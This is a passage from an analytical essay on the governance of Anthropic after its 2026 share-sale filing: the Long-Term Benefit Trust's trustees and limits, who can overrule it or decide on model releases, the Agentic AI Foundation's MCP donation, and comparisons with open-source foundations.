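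Trustees can still have a personal interest in staying on good terms with the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, but a ban on owning shares does little to prevent this conflict of interest if a trustee can expect a senior job at the company. The Ethereum Foundation had a similar problem when its researchers advised EigenLayer.

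The four remaining trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Their backgrounds may suit their main task, which is to pick directors, but would be less useful if they had to judge a disputed test result themselves.

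### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's outside lawyers, describes a safeguard that would let a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders intervene in the trust. The required majority was to rise over time.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" and think there was a good reason for it. They study the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which had guardians of its social mission. They think those guardians harmed both investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's, partly because investors can remove a guardian that goes wrong. But this power also makes the trust a weaker constraint, because trustees who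 know that investors can dismiss them have a reason to avoid the refusals that investors would mind most.

After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E shares. OpenAI's employees needed a revolt to overrule their board in 2023, but Anthropic's may be able to overrule the trust by voting. The founders would need their support, so the trust should survive a dispute if it persuades the staff. Many employees presumably also own ordinary shares, though, and would lose money if the trust's refusal hurt the company.

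The trust's position should improve as founders leave. Once their special share lapses, only the trust will hold special voting power over the board. For now, the founders, who are the most likely to disagree with the trust, hold half of what they need to overrule it.

### Who decides on releases

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, said shortly before the public filing that Anthropic's trust could block important decisions. The prospectus gives the trustees less power, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise executives and choose directors, but the prospectus expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if "block" means that the directors chosen by the trust could outvote the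 others.

Executives and staff decide how to build and release Claude, under the board's supervision. The prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the trust fills. Narasimhan may bring useful experience from an industry where a regulator can keep a product off the market for years, but neither man is an AI researcher.

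If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the executives and ask their directors to raise it. If those directors declined, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then order the chief executive to wait, and dismiss him if he refused. This could work in a long disagreement about how to run Anthropic, but it is too slow to stop a release planned for next week unless the directors already agree with the trustees.

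The trust's known public acts are appointments of trustees and directors. Anthropic is not publicly known to have changed a decision because the trust objected, though the trust may have objected privately. loops found that Anthropic's charter, as it stood before the share sale, required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A trustee could have used such a notice to talk the company out of a plan without outsiders knowing. The agreement that governs the trust was also not public in early October.

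Anthropic's contractual commitments would make a refusal harder. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. Executives could argue that a long delay threatens the income needed to meet them. But Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, more than that year's commitments, so it could probably afford to delay one model for a few months.

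### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Block gave away

Anthropic also sponsors an ordinary software foundation. The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on December 9, 2025, to look after software for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Its founding projects came from three companies:

- Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to connect to tools and data.
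- Block, the payments company behind Square, gave goose, a program for building and running agents.
- OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a convention for files that tell coding agents how to work on a particular project.

The members pay for the foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the top class, Platinum, started with eight members, the three donors plus Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Another 41 companies joined in the lower classes. In February 2026 the foundation announced 97 more members and a new governing board chair, David Nalley. The foundation is legally a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, so it is not a separate organization with its own treasury.

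Under the Linux Foundation's rule on technical decisions, MCP's maintainers should decide on changes to it. If most of them work for Anthropic, the company could keep much of its influence, as Meta did at PyTorch.

The foundation is well placed to refuse a donor on matters it controls. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's largest competitors, help pay for the foundation and use MCP in their own products, so they would have a reason to object if Anthropic tried to put a restrictive license on MCP under the same name. The foundation could publish the open version and, if it owns the name, keep Anthropic from using it.

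Anthropic has little reason to try. It earns its money from Claude, which becomes more useful as more tools support MCP. The protocol already had more than 10,000 published connections to tools and data when Anthropic gave it away. IBM was in a similar position with Linux. The foundation's four press releases from December 2025 to April 2026 cover its launch, new members and events. A refusal would more likely appear in minutes or code discussions, since foundations seldom publicize disputes with donors.

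None of the three donations includes an AI model, the computers that run it or the rules for deciding whether it is safe, so the Agentic AI Foundation cannot stop Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing anything. It could have a smaller effect on safety through MCP. The standard could require an application to ask the user before a model deletes files, and the foundation could refuse the MCP name to products that skip this step. Java's owners used tests and a trademark in much the same way. A company could still build an unsafe agent without the name, and users might not care that it was missing.

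### Where the software record stops applying

Other people can usually see when a company breaks an agreement about a name or a license. Synadia's trademark registrations were public, and HashiCorp had to publish Terraform's new license for it to have any effect. But a company can skip a safety test without publishing anything. The public learned of the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI described them, and might never have heard of them if the incident had not affected another company.

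Software breaches can be hidden too, but Hellwig, the kernel developer who sued VMware, could at least examine the product it sold. A part-time trustee cannot examine a model in the same way and has to rely on the company's staff or on outside evaluators the company has given access.

A safety overseer also often has to act before a breach, while a foundation that protects a trademark can act afterward. Terraform's users lost little by waiting until the license had changed to launch a fork, but with an AI model the damage may come before anyone responds. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), or someone steals them, it cannot get them back.

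For the same reason, a delay is more useful in AI safety than in a software dispute. At Tezos the delay achieved little. If a safety committee holds back a model for two months and engineers use the time to fix a flaw, the committee has achieved its aim even though the release goes ahead. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the harm.

Users of open-source software can also protect themselves by leaving for a fork, and a sponsor that fears this may behave better. But the people most at risk from an unsafe AI model may not be its customers. If attackers use a model against someone's hospital, that person can't protect the hospital by switching to a competitor's model.

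The CNCF held the NATS repository and could keep publishing the software without Synadia. But if Anthropic's trust fell out with the company, it would have no copy of Claude to run. The company employs the engineers and signs the contracts for computing. If it ignored an order to halt a release, stopping the release would depend on a court's willingness to enforce the order.

In the software and crypto cases, foundations constrained their sponsors when they could see what the sponsor was doing and could withhold something they owned or held under a contract. By that standard, Anthropic's trust has a strong right to choose directors, which a court can enforce because the trust legally owns the share. It has much less power to enforce safety promises. If Anthropic loosened its own safety policy, the trustees would have no contract to cite and would have to work through the board.

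### A right over the product itself

A good reply to this pessimism is that OpenAI's committee can forbid OpenAI to release a model, whereas the CNCF could withhold a name and a web address from Synadia but could not forbid it to ship software. Because the committee has direct power over releases, it does not need to own anything that users value or to persuade the public. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays suggests that the committee has used this power.

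Bootstrap came closest to this among the earlier cases, because ECC could not sell its main assets without the charity's approval. Bootstrap's refusal stopped one sale but could not keep the developers from leaving.

OpenAI's staff would find leaving much harder. Zcash's code was open, but OpenAI's leading models are closed, and employees who left could not lawfully take them. They would need a rival's computers or many billions of dollars to build an equivalent. In the earlier model, a departing team would keep a small share of the gain and face a very high moving cost, so a refusal over a closed AI model should hold better than one over open software.

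This advantage does not help if the company can get what it wants without leaving, as when OpenAI's employees and investors changed the board in 2023. The committee also cannot halt something it has not heard about. But these weaknesses lie in who serves on the committee and what they are told, and both are easier to fix than the absence of any right.

Anthropic's trust could bring about a similar right through the directors it elects. A board resolution gave OpenAI's committee its authority, and these directors could propose one too. If all four seats were filled and those directors agreed, they would have the votes to let the safety and risk committee halt a release. The founders could object, and they might be able to overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. They would then have to explain to the new shareholders and the public why a company founded on safety did not want its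 directors to be able to stop a release.
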